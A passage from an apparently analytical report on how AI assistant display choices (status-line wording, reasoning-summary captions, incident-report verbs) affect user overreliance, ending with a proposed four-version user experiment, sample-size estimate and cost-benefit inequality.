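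The choice of wording for the status line depends almost entirely on accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason's small test of "The AI is thinking..." found no benefit, but did not compare it with another message. None of these studies compared "Thinking" with "Working" over the same wait, and they don't prove that "Thinking" does harm. "Working" is just as short, tells users what they need to know, and avoids the disputed claim that the model thinks. Whichever word a company uses, the line should appear only while the model is computing, because even "Working" would be false during an added delay.

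There is more evidence about the caption. Hint tests show that traces often omit what changed an answer, and Levy and colleagues found that readers are bad at inferring which sentence led to which. "Here's how I thought it through" therefore implies an account of the model's reasoning that the summary can't be relied on to give. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw summaries trusted the AI more but didn't score any better, which is a reason to word the captions above summaries carefully.

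These findings show that the warning is true, which is a reason to use it, but not that it would reduce overreliance. The same caption would appear above every answer, right or wrong, so it wouldn't help people tell which ones to reject. In signal detection terms, it would probably raise the threshold for accepting answers (c) without improving discrimination (d'), much as the random hedges did. It might also have no effect once people had seen it 50 times. Its effect on behavior still needs to be tested.

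In the incident report, the operational version replaces "decided" and adds a sentence about the pharmacy. The candle experiment supports naming whoever was involved. The evidence for changing the verb is much weaker, because Petersen and Almor found almost no difference in average ratings, and Epstein and colleagues changed the AI's behavior as well as the wording.

A third version would keep "decided" and still name the pharmacy: "The assistant decided to omit the warning, and the pharmacy had set it to send replies without review." The experiments don't show that this wording would make readers excuse the pharmacy any more. "Omitted" is preferable because the investigators can confirm it from the log, whereas "decided that the customer didn't need" a warning makes a claim about why it was missing. If the investigators had only 20 words, they should use them to describe the review setting.

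### What to measure before releasing a display

A lab can find out how its own display affects users by testing it with answers the lab already knows are right or wrong. The wrong answers should contain mistakes the model really made, including omissions, because planted errors may be easier to spot. Every group of users should judge the same answers, so that differences between groups can't come from the model's accuracy. Testing four versions of the display would separate the effects that most studies have mixed together.

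| Version | Wait before the answer | Label | Reasoning summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | None | No |
| Answer after a wait | As in the product | None | No |
| Neutral display | As in the product | "Working" | Yes |
| Full display | As in the product | "Thinking" | Yes |

Comparing the full display with the neutral display shows the effect of the word. Comparing the neutral display with the answer after a wait shows the effect of the summary and its neutral label, and comparing the answer after a wait with the answer alone shows the effect of the wait. Comparing the full display with the answer alone shows the whole feature's effect on users.

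Participants should say whether they would act on each answer, and be free to look things up or ask follow-up questions, as they would at home. The lab should report the share of right answers they accept (H) and the share of wrong answers they accept (F), then calculate d' and c. It can also collect trust ratings. Some participants should also receive a relevant fact that the model lacks, such as an old allergy, because Chen, Gao and Liang found that displayed reasoning made people in that situation agree with the AI more.

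Such a test needs many more people than most of the published experiments had. Suppose F is 50% with the answer alone, and the lab wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% at the usual significance level. If all judgments were independent, it would need about 1,560 judgments of wrong answers per version. But judgments by the same person tend to be alike. If each participant judges eight wrong answers and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 2,650 judgments, or some 330 people per version. Palod and colleagues had about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition. A company with millions of users can recruit enough people.

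The lab then has to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the share of the product's answers that are right, W the cost of accepting a wrong answer and R the cost of rejecting a right one. If the display raises both rates, it does more good than harm when

p × (rise in H) × R > (1 − p) × (rise in F) × W

Suppose that 95% of answers are right, and that the display raises H from 70% to 75% and F from 50% to 60%. The left side is 0.0475R and the right side is 0.005W, so the display helps on balance unless accepting a wrong answer is more than 9.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. It probably isn't for restaurant recommendations, but it almost certainly is when the question is about two medicines that are dangerous together. The lab should write down the ratio it considers acceptable before it sees the results.
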